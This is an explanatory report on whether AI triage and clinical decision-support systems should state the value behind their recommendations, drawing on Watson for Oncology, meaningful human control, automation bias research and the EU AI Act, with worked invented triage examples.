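# Stating the value behind an AI recommendation when people must decide fast

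## How a recommendation combines forecasts with a value

Triage means sorting patients by priority when there isn't enough care for all of them. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* describes how it began on battlefields, where armies put preserving manpower ahead of the wounded soldier's health. Civilian medicine adopted the practice with other aims. On an ordinary day, an emergency service tries to give each patient the best care it can. In a disaster, according to *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool*, the aim shifts to saving as many people as possible, so the order of treatment can change even though the injuries are the same.

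*Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools that researchers are exploring for cardiac intensive care. These tools forecast which patients will deteriorate and help to judge who is a candidate for artificial heart and lung support. A recommendation from such a tool rests partly on forecasts and partly on a value, such as saving the most lives or treating the sickest first. Some ethicists and designers want the system to state that value openly. This report calls the value behind a recommendation its *guiding value*, and the words or display that present it to the user a *value statement*. The *decider* is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, often with very little time.

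### The parts of a recommendation

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and three patients who need it. Their ages, symptoms and test results are facts. A model uses these facts to forecast each patient's chance of survival with the bed and without it.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Added chance | Years ahead if the patient survives | Expected life-years gained |
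|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 70 | 40% | 80% | 0.40 | 12 | 4.8 |
| B, aged 30 | 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| C, aged 55 | 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 25 | 5.0 |

*Expected lives saved* is the sum, over everyone affected, of the added chance of survival that an option gives each of them. For an option *x*,

$$E(x) = \sum_i \left[p_i(x) - p_i(0)\right]$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>(x)* is person *i*'s chance of survival under that option and *p<sub>i</sub>(0)* is the chance if nobody gets the bed. By this measure the bed goes to A. Multiply each person's added chance by the years that person can expect to live, and it goes to B. A rule that puts the sickest first gives it to C, and a lottery could give it to any of them.

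All three families could accept every percentage in the table and still disagree about who should get the bed. Better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement. Software that ranks A first has therefore already applied a value, even if a doctor makes the final decision.

Designers of clinical decision support (software that helps physicians choose a diagnosis or treatment) usually try to stay out of ethics by informing physicians and leaving the decision to them. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* argues that this is not enough. Forecasts of outcomes serve a utilitarian aim, the greatest total benefit, and cannot settle a decision when what is at stake is hard to measure. Showing only the data, without a recommendation, does not help much either, because the wording can affect the choice. In a 1982 experiment the article cites, most physicians preferred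 surgery to radiation when they read that 90% of surgical patients survived, but only half did when they read that 10% died.

People also make choices earlier in the process. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2022) divides the work of advising on a decision into a description of the situation, a formulation of the problem, a model that evaluates the options, and a final recommendation. In the case of the bed, somebody decided that the problem was who gets it, not whether another hospital could take one of the patients, and chose to compare these three people while ignoring whoever might arrive tonight. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that clients may agree to such assumptions without realising how much a change in any of them could alter the outcome.

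### Common candidates for the value

Medical ethicists have proposed several lists of values for allocating scarce care. In 2020, Emanuel and colleagues named four: giving priority to the worst off, getting the most benefit from the resource, treating people equally, and rewarding usefulness to others. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* applies these values to neurosurgery. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* builds on eight principles that Persad and colleagues had discussed before 2020.

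Saving the most lives probably has the broadest support. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* finds that rival moral theories support it for different reasons, and quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Saving the most life-years also depends on how long each survivor can expect to live, so it tends to favour the young. "Maximise benefits" can mean either goal, so a user given only that phrase must guess whether to choose patient A or patient B.

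Giving priority to the worst off usually means treating the sickest first. Persad and colleagues rejected that rule because it ignores a patient's prognosis, though other ethicists dispute their view. Giving patients equal chances could mean holding a lottery. *Emergency department triage* suggests that in an emergency department it would presumably mean first come, first served.

Some duties are owed to particular people, such as a doctor's duty to the patient already in her care. *Admission to intensive care* calls this fidelity to the individual patient and accepts that it has to give way to some extent when beds run short. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* notes that some European countries nevertheless forbid doctors to withdraw intensive care from one patient to give it to another with a better prognosis. A person's usefulness to others applies in fewer cases.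 It can justify early vaccines for front-line health workers in a pandemic, but *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* finds it hard to reconcile with the equal worth of people who need a transplant.

These values often lead to the same recommendation. If one patient will die without a bed and another is stable, the first gets the bed. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* points out that one can defend this choice either because it does the most good or because the sickest deserve help first. Someone who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which value the system follows, and the difference matters when a patient is very sick but unlikely to benefit.

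### How the value gets into the system

Developers can specify a value most directly by giving the system an *objective function*, a formula that scores every option so that the system can pick the one with the highest score. The sum of added survival chances above is one example.

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, used a simpler scoring rule in a simulated pandemic hospital. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. A questionnaire had asked the human partner whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and each stated preference added or subtracted a quarter of a point. Scores of 2.5 and above led to intensive care, scores from 1.5 up to 2.5 to the general ward, and anything lower to home. If the partner stated all four preferences, an average case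 who fitted three of them moved up to intensive care (2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5), and a severe case who fitted none moved down to the ward (3 − 1 = 2). One may well dislike this rule, but anyone who reads it can see what it favours.

A system that learns from past decisions has no such line to read. For another of their agents, van der Waa and colleagues asked ten non-experts to assign care to each of 16 patients, and the agent then advised the most popular choice that was still available. The ten people had no limit on beds, so their answers show what care they thought each patient should get when considered alone, but not who they thought should go without, which is the moral question in triage. Real hospital records do reflect scarcity, but they also reflect anything else that influenced the doctors' decisions. Vicent and colleagues use the term "hidden moral triage" for the possible influence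 of undocumented factors, such as frailty, social circumstances or a family that argues well, on who gets advanced care. A model that fits the records closely may reproduce that influence.

A value can also enter through a *proxy*, a quantity that developers use because it is easy to measure. *Beyond Individual Triage* argues that ranking patients by waiting time (first come, first served), though it looks neutral, puts people who live far from a hospital at a disadvantage. It also argues that this rule saves fewer lives in a shortage, because patients with better chances may arrive late. Cost can mislead too. If a system treats high past spending as a sign of need, patients who could not afford care will look healthier than they are.

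Even a tie-breaking rule can bring a value into a recommendation. When two patients had the same score and one bed remained, the autonomous agent in the simulated hospital gave the bed to the first patient. This amounts to first come, first served, a principle the questionnaire did not cover.

### What the usual explanations leave out

In research on explainable AI, van der Waa and colleagues describe three ways to tell users why a system produced its output. A confidence explanation reports the system's confidence in its output, for instance as the share of similar past cases in which it was correct. A feature attribution lists the facts that most influenced the output, such as age and severity of symptoms. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system chose one option over another.

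A system can provide confidence scores, feature attributions and contrastive explanations without naming the value that guides its recommendation. High confidence in a triage recommendation may only mean that it matches what earlier doctors did. Van der Waa and colleagues note that feature attributions show which feature was important but not why. Severity may rank highest because severe cases gain most from treatment or because the system puts the worst off first. The contrastive explanation "A rather than B, because A is more severely ill" doesn't tell users which reason applies either. A contrastive explanation could also name the value, but the format doesn't require it.

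Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a donor organ. A system recommends patient A over patient B and cites A's age or number of children. The doctor responsible for the choice still cannot justify it, because other factors favoured B. She needs to know the trade-offs that the designers built into the system, though it is disputed whether numbers can capture such trade-offs. A value statement for the intensive care bed might read: "This ranking aims to save the most lives. It gives no extra weight to younger patients." This statement is incomplete, but it shows a doctor who thinks that B's fifty years should count where she disagrees with the ranking.

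### Human control and automation bias

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of lethal decisions and responsible for them. Policy-makers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

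*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. Good results are not enough to meet this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow. It did well at first but failed when shown a husky in the snow. A triage system could likewise pick the right patients for a while because of a coincidental pattern in old records.

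*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, however many people are "in the loop". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) still uses both conditions and finds them demanding for newer systems that act more independently.

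The account deliberately leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad aim, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Someone therefore has to decide which values a triage system should follow before anyone can judge whether it tracks the relevant reasons. *Many roads lead to Rome* applies this point to clinical decision support. A value statement is relevant to tracking because it gives the decider something to compare with her own reasons, but it is relevant to tracing only if she understands it.

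People may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were staged and concerned a question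 with a right answer, so the result shows how readily people adopt a machine's judgement of fact, but not whether they adopt its values as readily. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reviews authors who worry most about over-reliance when users are short of time or overloaded.

### What "time pressure" covers

"Short of time" can mean hours, minutes or seconds. Staff on a pandemic ward may have hours to decide who gets the next bed, although patients can worsen while they wait. Trauma and cardiac teams often have minutes. Vicent and colleagues describe how these teams must stabilise the patient and think about the ethics at the same time. Responders at a mass-casualty accident may sort each victim in 30 to 60 seconds, and a drone operator with a moving target may have less time than that.

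Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group's definition of human control, which requires that people can make informed choices in time to influence the system. The definition covers choices made within seconds as well as those made during the months of preparation and design before a mission. In the fastest cases, people have to exercise most of their control during that earlier period. For example, the default policy in a split-second emergency is for pilots to defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, though they can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that much of the pilot's responsibility lies in checking before the flight whether the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

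## Arguments for and against showing the value

A doctor who sees patient A at the top of the ranking for the intensive care bed can accept that ranking or reject it. Supporters of value statements think this choice means little if nobody has told her that the ranking aims to save the most lives. Their case has five steps:

1. A recommendation depends on a guiding value as well as on forecasts.
2. A decider who doesn't know the guiding value cannot contest it.
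3. If she accepts the recommendation anyway, she endorses that value unknowingly.
4. She cannot fully answer for a value that she had no means of knowing.
5. Either her responsibility is therefore hollow, or someone must show her the value.

A critic can raise three objections to this argument. First, the doctor can contest a recommendation without knowing the value behind it. She can look at the three patients and say that C should have the bed, even if she can't tell whether she disagrees with the system about C's chances or about what the bed is for. Second, ignorance doesn't always excuse her, because she bears some blame for it if she could have asked during her training how the ranking works and never did. Third, the final step overlooks an arrangement in which the hospital's management is responsible for the value and the doctor only for applying it.

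These replies narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it. Even if management is responsible for the value, the doctor has to know it to apply it to a case that management didn't foresee. But the argument doesn't establish when she should learn it. A written policy that she studied months ago may work as well as a line on the screen, and probably better if she has only thirty seconds to decide.

Similar demands have come up in several fields. Defence researchers reached them through the debate on meaningful human control. In medicine, attempts to put ethical principles into software go back at least to 2006, when Anderson and Anderson introduced an ethics adviser called MedEthEx. It never got past testing, according to Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* In 2021, *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical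 Care Clinical Decision Support* called for "value-aware" software that would help physicians weigh competing values. The idea of a value statement would be hard to credit to any one of these.

### Watson for Oncology

The medical debate took shape around one product, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) examined what it could mean for shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on what matters to the patient. She argues that if the value judgements in such a system are "fixed and covert", medicine risks moving back towards paternalism. The doctor would bring the patient a list that already reflected someone else's view of a good outcome.

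McDougall doesn't conclude that hospitals should avoid such systems, but calls for "value-flexible" AI that can respond to each patient's goals. A well-designed system could prompt doctor and patient to talk openly about values, which they may not otherwise do in a busy clinic.

*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) quotes at length McDougall's description of how Watson ranked cancer treatments. Watson took details such as age and stage of cancer from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). McDougall writes that it ranked them on outcome statistics presented as "disease-free survival", which means survival after treatment without signs of the cancer. This measure differs from both length of life and quality of life. A patient might prefer a treatment with a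 higher risk of relapse if it spared her months of vomiting. Doctors could look up such side effects in Watson, but McDougall describes the ranking itself as based on disease-free survival.

Even this may not fully describe Watson's guiding value. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, and their habits and preferences presumably shaped which treatments it marked green. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study of breast cancer treatment in the United States, mentions a possible sign of this. During pilot testing at another American cancer centre, oncologists noticed that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than their own institution preferred. The study gives no data on the point. A doctor who saw only the ranking couldn't tell whether it gave more weight to avoiding relapse than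 the local doctors did or relied on a different estimate of how well older women tolerate treatment.

Researchers mostly tested Watson by measuring how often it agreed with doctors, which is of limited use for identifying the value behind a recommendation. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease. Di Nucci and his co-authors point out that two early studies counted agreement whenever the doctors' choice appeared in either the green or the amber group, so Watson could rank a different treatment first and still count as agreeing. The order of the options reflects a value, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence that Watson's ranking matched the doctors' priorities for the patient.

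### Di Nucci's objections and a revision

Ezio Di Nucci, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, raised three objections to McDougall. One was that she confused AI with machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. The distinction matters for Watson, which the review of the 26 studies describes as having only limited machine learning and a knowledge base curated by experts. But McDougall's argument applies even if Watson learns nothing, because experts who write a ranking rule by hand can build a value into it without users knowing. If anything, a handwritten rule is easier to disclose than a learned one.

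Di Nucci also thought McDougall had missed what machine learning could do for personalised medicine. In *Bioethics Professor*, a DataEthics interview, he says Watson is better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of a patient's values and wishes. McDougall could accept this as a hope, since it is close to what she means by value-flexible AI, but it doesn't describe a system that ranks treatments by disease-free survival for every patient. To personalise the ranking, somebody has to ask patients what they value or infer it from data about similar people. Benzinger and his co-authors report that some ethicists think inferring values threatens autonomy, because it reduces a person's preferences to statistical correlations with social and demographic features.

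In the same interview, Di Nucci worries about the opposite danger. If Watson's calculations included the patient's values, its advice might become opaque and no longer "purely medical", and then nobody could responsibly base a shared decision on it. This is a good reason to keep forecasts and values apart on the screen, but not to leave values out, because a ranking needs some standard of what counts as better, such as disease-free survival. In their chapter, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela come much closer to McDougall's view. They write that users need to know what Watson treats as a good outcome, and give end-of-life care as an example of where disease-free survival may not be the right goal.

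Di Nucci also objects that McDougall fails to separate advice from decisions. He argues that patients should take part in deciding, but that collecting the evidence is a job for experts and their tools. If Watson only advises, the doctor and patient still decide according to their own values.

How much it helps to show the value depends on how people use the advice. The 2020 chapter describes a continuum, from giving Watson very little influence to letting it control which treatment the doctor recommends. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems by their "effective decision influence". A system has such influence if its output materially shapes which options doctors consider, how they rank them, or which patients they regard as eligible, even if it formally only advises. They warn that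 a risk score can become an "implicit veto". For example, a model forecasts a 20% chance of death during or soon after an operation, and the team concludes that the patient is not a candidate. The forecast alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because someone still has to compare it with the risk of not operating and with what the patient would accept. Doctors can skip that comparison once they label the patient "high-risk", and a triage team with only a minute to decide is especially likely to do so.

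In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied to Di Nucci that her own view was never "technoapocalyptic" and that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes then tried to make the dispute more precise by borrowing the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between *decisional autonomy* (roughly, choosing on the basis of one's own values and sound beliefs) and *practical autonomy* (being able to act on that choice). They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. Colouring a treatment red could put a patient off an option that suits her. If the literature behind the system barely covers a treatment, she may never get the chance to choose it. A value statement could help counter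 the effect of the colour but would do little about the missing treatment.

Debrabander and Mertes also propose a way to test Watson's effect on autonomy. Researchers who study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that set out the options, measure *value congruence*, the match between what patients say matters to them and what they choose. The same measure could show how much a ranking leads patients away from their own goals, if at all, and which patients it affects. Finally, they connect McDougall's value-flexible AI to value-sensitive design, an established approach in which designers study the values at stake and build technology around them.

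### From one patient to many

All of this concerns one patient choosing a treatment for herself, so it is fairly clear that her values should count most. If she cares more about the next six months than the next ten years, a system that adapts to her is working as it should.

When patients A, B and C all need the same bed, each family may well favour the rule that gives it to their own relative, so the system can no longer adapt to the patient's values. Adapting to the doctor's values would be worse. If the day doctor sets the system to save the most lives and the night doctor sets it to save the most life-years, A would get the bed at noon and B would get it at midnight, though nothing about either patient has changed.

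When an AI makes a recommendation for a single patient, it is a fault for its value to be either "fixed" or "covert", to use McDougall's words. In triage, a fixed value has an advantage, because people with the same needs get the same treatment whoever is on duty. A covert value is still a fault, and more people have a reason to object to it. The doctor needs to know the value, and so do the patients who lose the bed, since they lose it under a rule they did not choose. Individual wishes still matter in some cases. If a patient refuses intensive care, the system should respect that and leave them out before it compares the others.

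Research on AI in clinical ethics has rarely addressed this change. Benzinger and his co-authors looked for reasons for and against using AI to support ethical decisions at the bedside and found 44 publications, only one based on empirical research. Nearly all the authors worked in the United States or Europe. The publications discussed five tools, and only one existed in working form, as a proof of concept.

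Patient autonomy dominated the debate. Supporters hoped that AI would predict what unconscious patients would want more accurately than relatives do, and would spare them some of the burden of deciding. Opponents doubted that software could follow real ethical deliberation, and feared that doctors who rely on it would lose their own skill at deliberating. Justice and explicability, which includes transparency about how a system reaches its output, came up much less often.

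One cause may be the tools themselves. Several of them predict a patient's own preferences, so questions about other patients don't arise. The one working tool, METHAD, gives a number between 0 (against a treatment) and 1 (in favour). Its developers chose to leave justice out of the algorithm, but a triage system has to account for it. The evidence so far mostly concerns tools for one patient at a time, so we can learn rather little from it about whether the benefits or the dangers carry over to triage.

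Value congruence also becomes harder to apply. Researchers could compare the decisions in a triage exercise with the decider's own values or with the hospital's adopted policy. These may conflict, so a decider who scores well by one standard could score badly by the other.

### Lending authority to a contestable value

Stating the value behind a recommendation might make people less critical of it. "This ranking aims to save the most lives" is hard to object to, so a doctor who reads it may stop questioning the ranking.

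Doctors, patients and ethicists have long disagreed about what cancer treatment should aim for. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela argue that IBM's corporate choice of disease-free survival as Watson's goal made one contested answer the default. They also suspect that designers choose a goal partly because they can quantify it. A hospital can count survivors more easily than it can measure whether it treated the worst off fairly, so designers may choose the countable value for reasons unrelated to ethics.

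The default value steers people whether or not anyone states it, but they can challenge it more easily when it is stated. Disclosure can also discourage bad choices of value. Some authors whom Benzinger and his colleagues reviewed fear that hospitals or insurers will build systems whose predictions favour the hospital's budget, and few hospitals would want to disclose that on the screen.

The objection also has a basis in the psychology of moral judgement, which Lozano (2026) reviews in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*. On one influential account, people react intuitively, rarely change that first response, and find reasons for it afterwards. If so, a value statement may only give the doctor a ready-made justification for a ranking she would have accepted anyway. The theories Lozano reviews differ on how large a part reasoning plays, so this possibility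 needs testing.

Lozano argues that evidence about how people judge can't show which value a hospital should adopt, and that choosing one requires a transparent process in which the people affected have a say and someone is accountable for the result. He draws on discourse ethics, a theory associated with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, which bases moral legitimacy on open discussion among those affected. A value chosen this way has some authority, and a statement that names the process gives the value no more authority than it deserves. Emergency patients can't hold this discussion on arrival, so it has to take place beforehand, with people who might one day be patients.

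This reply addresses whether the value deserves deference, but not the problem of a hurried reader who would defer to any confident sentence. For that reader, the wording itself needs to express some doubt. If she reads "This ranking aims to save the most lives, not to put the sickest first," she can at least see that the hospital gave up one priority for another.

### A hurried decider and a careful policy

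The opposite worry is that showing the value will make the decider disagree too easily. Suppose a hospital spends a year consulting patients, lawyers and staff, and settles on saving the most lives. A tired doctor reads this on the screen, feels that the sickest patient should come first, and gives the bed to C. If the value had been hidden, she would not have reacted against it.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) models this conflict. A *strategic decision-maker*, such as a ministry, picks an algorithm to serve goals for society as a whole. A *practical decision-maker*, such as a caseworker in a job centre, reviews each recommendation and makes the final decision. In the paper's example, an employment service predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and then recommends who should get funding for training.

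The strategic decision-maker looks for the algorithm *A* with the highest value of

$$F(A) = g(A) + \sum_m w_m\,\rho_m(A)$$

Here *g* measures how well the algorithm does its main task. Each *ρ<sub>m</sub>* is a statistic about society that matters ethically, such as the change in unemployment among women, and the weight *w<sub>m</sub>* expresses how much it matters. The weight is negative when a lower figure is better. The policy's values lie in the choice of statistics and weights.

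If caseworkers, the practical decision-makers, can replace every recommendation with their own, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which values the system realises. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that limiting overrides doesn't remove the problem. Even if caseworkers can change only a small share of cases, a strategic decision-maker who ignores their behaviour will sometimes pick the wrong algorithm.

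An invented triage example shows how. Suppose rule X would save 40 lives per 100 decisions if doctors always followed it, and rule Y would save 38. Doctors find some results of rule X repugnant and override them, which brings its total down to 36. They leave rule Y alone. A planner who looks only at the rules on paper chooses X and loses two lives per 100 decisions compared with Y. One cautious approach is to pick the algorithm that does best under the least favourable overrides:

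$$A^* = \arg\max_A \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi)$$

where *Π(A)* is the set of ways in which the overseers could end up treating people when they work with algorithm *A*.

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran simulations, without human participants, to see how much a few overrides matter. They used a standard set of 506 housing records from the Boston area. The algorithm predicted whether home values in an area were above or below the median, and a penalty in its objective function discouraged decisions that tracked two sensitive attributes, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. The intended weights were 0.5 and 0.25, but many other weightings produced decisions that differed from the intended ones in at most 1% of cases. An overseer who changes one decision in a hundred might therefore be putting quite different values into effect.

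That result is also partly reassuring. If very different weights lead to almost the same decisions, the value matters in only a small number of cases, and a hospital could concentrate on those.

In another simulation, the overseer changed recommendations to match the correct answers in the records. The fairness measures got worse as these corrections increased, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to bias in the data. The overseer therefore undermined the policy despite having good intentions and better information.

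Tschiatschek and colleagues then split the records into two groups, as if each had its own overseer who understood the policy and pursued it within that group. Compared with optimising for everyone at once, the penalty for the first attribute fell from 6.65 to 5.94, but the penalty for the second rose from 3.40 to 3.88 (lower is better). Both differences are close in size to their standard errors, so chance could account for them, and the predictions were right only 45% to 48% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The figures therefore illustrate the problem but don't measure its size. The same problem could arise in a disaster if two wards each tried to save the most lives among their own patients and competed for the same ventilators. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing overseers running figures on others' decisions.

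None of this is a reason to hide the value. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that decision-makers can't serve a goal they don't know. A caseworker who could perfectly predict who would find work might give training to those with the best prospects, unaware that the ministry also wanted to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications. She wouldn't learn this from the standard explanations of why an algorithm made a prediction. Still, the simulations don't show that people who know the policy depart from it less often. Some would probably depart from it more often, because they would discover that they disagree with it.

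Tschiatschek and colleagues think that the strategic decision-maker should control long-term goals, and that overseers should mainly correct the model's errors or account for facts it lacks. That seems right for triage most of the time, because the people who set the policy had months to consider it and can apply it to everyone. If doctors chose C over A in ten out of a hundred such cases, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 40 to 38, and whether a patient got the bed would depend on which doctor was working.

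The case for the policy depends on how the hospital adopted it, though. Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge that their model is top-down and technocratic and raises questions about democracy. Doctors have little moral reason to follow a policy that management wrote in private to control costs.

How much freedom the doctor should have to depart from the recommendation depends on her reason. If she has seen that A's pupils no longer react to light, the forecast is out of date, and giving the bed to B serves the hospital's value better than following the ranking. She should have wide freedom to do that. She also has to use her judgement, guided by the policy's purpose, in cases the policy doesn't cover, such as a patient whom another hospital could take within the hour. But if she prefers B because B is young, she is replacing the hospital's value with her own. She should be able to refuse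 an unlawful or plainly wrongful instruction, but ordinary disagreement with the policy is better raised before the emergency or in a review afterwards. Even a one-word record of her reason would be useful in that review.

She needs the value statement to know whether she is correcting the system or overruling the hospital.

Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated model without a defensible reason may act as irresponsibly as one who follows it blindly. This is persuasive for forecasts, because a study can show that a model predicts deaths better than surgeons do. But such a study can't show that saving lives matters more than helping the sickest, so a system's accuracy gives a doctor no reason to defer to the value behind its recommendation. Any reason to defer to that value has to come from the authority of the policy that set it.

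### Who takes the blame

Showing the value could protect the institution to the detriment of the person with the least time to think. For example, a hospital could display the value behind a recommendation, give the doctor forty seconds to decide, and point out afterwards that it had told her.

Hiding the value doesn't protect the doctor, however, because a family will still ask her why their father didn't get the bed. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela consider a doctor who answers a patient's question about a treatment with "It was Watson's first choice". They think this is possibly worse than "It's my first choice", because a patient can at least challenge the doctor in front of her, while the algorithm is an authority she can't see and can't be expected to understand. A doctor who knows the value can give the family a reason and tell them who chose the value.

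The better response is to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. Leivaditis and colleagues separate duties that a professional can't delegate, responsibilities that the wider system shares, and authority that stays with the patient. They warn against making surgeons solely responsible for failures that began in software design, in how an institution introduced the system, or in regulation. For a triage system, this would mean that those who adopted the value answer for it, the developer answers for whether the software follows it, and the doctor answers for what she could reasonably have noticed and done in the time she had.

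On this division, a line of text shown seconds before a decision can't transfer responsibility for the value. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone who is in a position to understand the system and their own accountability for it. Training and a real power to refuse might put a person in that position, but nobody can get there in forty seconds. People who act on a machine's advice under time pressure may also feel less responsible for the result, which is another reason to settle the matter in advance.

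### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage and for dispatching emergency services. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

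Neither article requires anyone to tell those people the guiding value. The closest provision is Annex IV, which requires the developer's technical documentation to state what the system optimises for. That documentation exists mainly so that authorities can check compliance, and a doctor may never see it. One could argue that nobody can interpret a ranking correctly without knowing its aim, which would bring value statements under Article 14, but this isn't explicit in the text. Article 14 also lets overseers override the system, but doesn't specify whether they may do so because they disagree with the value. Tschiatschek and colleagues mention the Act, then a draft, as a framework that implies a powerful overseer, and complain that the role remains poorly defined.

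These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it won't give a drone operator the right to know the goal behind a targeting recommendation.

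## What the value statement has to say

The AI Act doesn't require a value statement, so designers can't look there for what to include in one. "This ranking aims to save the most lives" is a start, but a rescue coordinator could agree with that aim and still not know what she was giving up by following the ranking. An invented case, small enough to check by hand, helps show what else she needs to know.

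### One set of forecasts, three recommendations

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, break a choice into four steps, using a fighter pilot who is hunting missile launchers. She lists what she could do, such as attacking from long range or from close in. She lists the possible results of each option (launcher destroyed or not, herself alive or not) and estimates how likely each result is. Then she decides how much each result is worth. In symbols, the score of an option *x* is

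$$U(x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\,V(o)$$

where *P(o | x)* is the probability of outcome *o* if she chooses *x*, and *V(o)* is the value of that outcome. The rational choice is the option with the highest sum. DeWees and his co-authors are careful to add that "rational" doesn't mean ethical here. The sum gives people as much as possible of what they say they value, even if they value the wrong things.

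Suppose an earthquake has trapped people at three sites. The coordinator has one team, which can reach only one site in time, and nobody will survive without help. All the figures are invented.

| Site | People | Chance of survival for each, if the team comes | Years of life left for each survivor | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years saved | Chance that at least one person survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
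| A | 10 | 30% | 12 | 3.0 | 36 | 97.2% |
| B | 4 | 60% | 60 | 2.4 | 144 | 97.4% |
| C | 2 | 90% | 35 | 1.8 | 63 | 99.0% |

For site A, expected lives are 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, and expected life-years are 3.0 × 12 = 36. If each person's survival is independent of the others', the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97.2%.

A system that maximises expected lives saved sends the team to A. One that maximises life-years sends it to B, and one that maximises the chance of bringing somebody out alive sends it to C. All three systems use the same forecasts and differ only in *V*. The first *V* counts survivors, the second counts their remaining years, and the third is 1 for any outcome with at least one survivor and 0 for the rest.

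Some values don't fit this formula. The coordinator might think that all sixteen people deserve an equal chance of rescue and want to draw lots. As long as *V* scores only outcomes, a lottery's score is an average of the three sites' scores, so it can never exceed the best of them. Drawing lots here would save 2.4 lives on average, compared with 3.0 at A. A system built on the formula will therefore never recommend a lottery, and the coordinator won't see that option on the screen unless a designer adds it.

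### Switching points

A *switching point* is the forecast or weight at which the recommendation would change to another option. Going to site A would save more lives on average than going to site B as long as 10*p* > 2.4, where *p* is the chance of survival at A. If that chance is below 24%, the recommendation changes to B.

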